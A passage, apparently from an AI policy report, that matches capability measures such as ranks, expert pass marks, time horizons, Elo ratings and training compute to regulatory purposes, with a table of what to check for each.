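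Ranks are suitable for choosing which models to examine first, but not for deciding when a model is safe enough to ignore, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when it falls to sixth place. An agency could use ranks to choose models for testing, then apply a fixed pass mark to those models and to any others that the agency or their developers have reason to worry about.

| Purpose | Suitable score | Main thing to check |
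|---|---|---|
| Require safeguards for a dangerous ability | Expert pass mark on a test of that ability | Whether the test resembles the real harm |
| Estimate how soon a model will reach a line | Anchored scale such as the ECI | Whether another curve gives a different date |
| Exempt a model that resembles one already tested | Probability that it is no more capable than the reference model | Whether the tests cover the relevant skills |
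| Explain to non-specialists how much work a model can do | Time horizon | The kind of task and the required success rate |
| Choose a few leading models to examine first | Rank, with its margin of error | Whether dangerous models fall outside the cut |
| Show how unusual a result is among people | Percentile | Who is in the comparison group |
| Predict which answers users will prefer | Elo rating | Whether the voters resemble those users |
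| Identify models for review before training ends | Training computation | Whether efficient models escape the rule |
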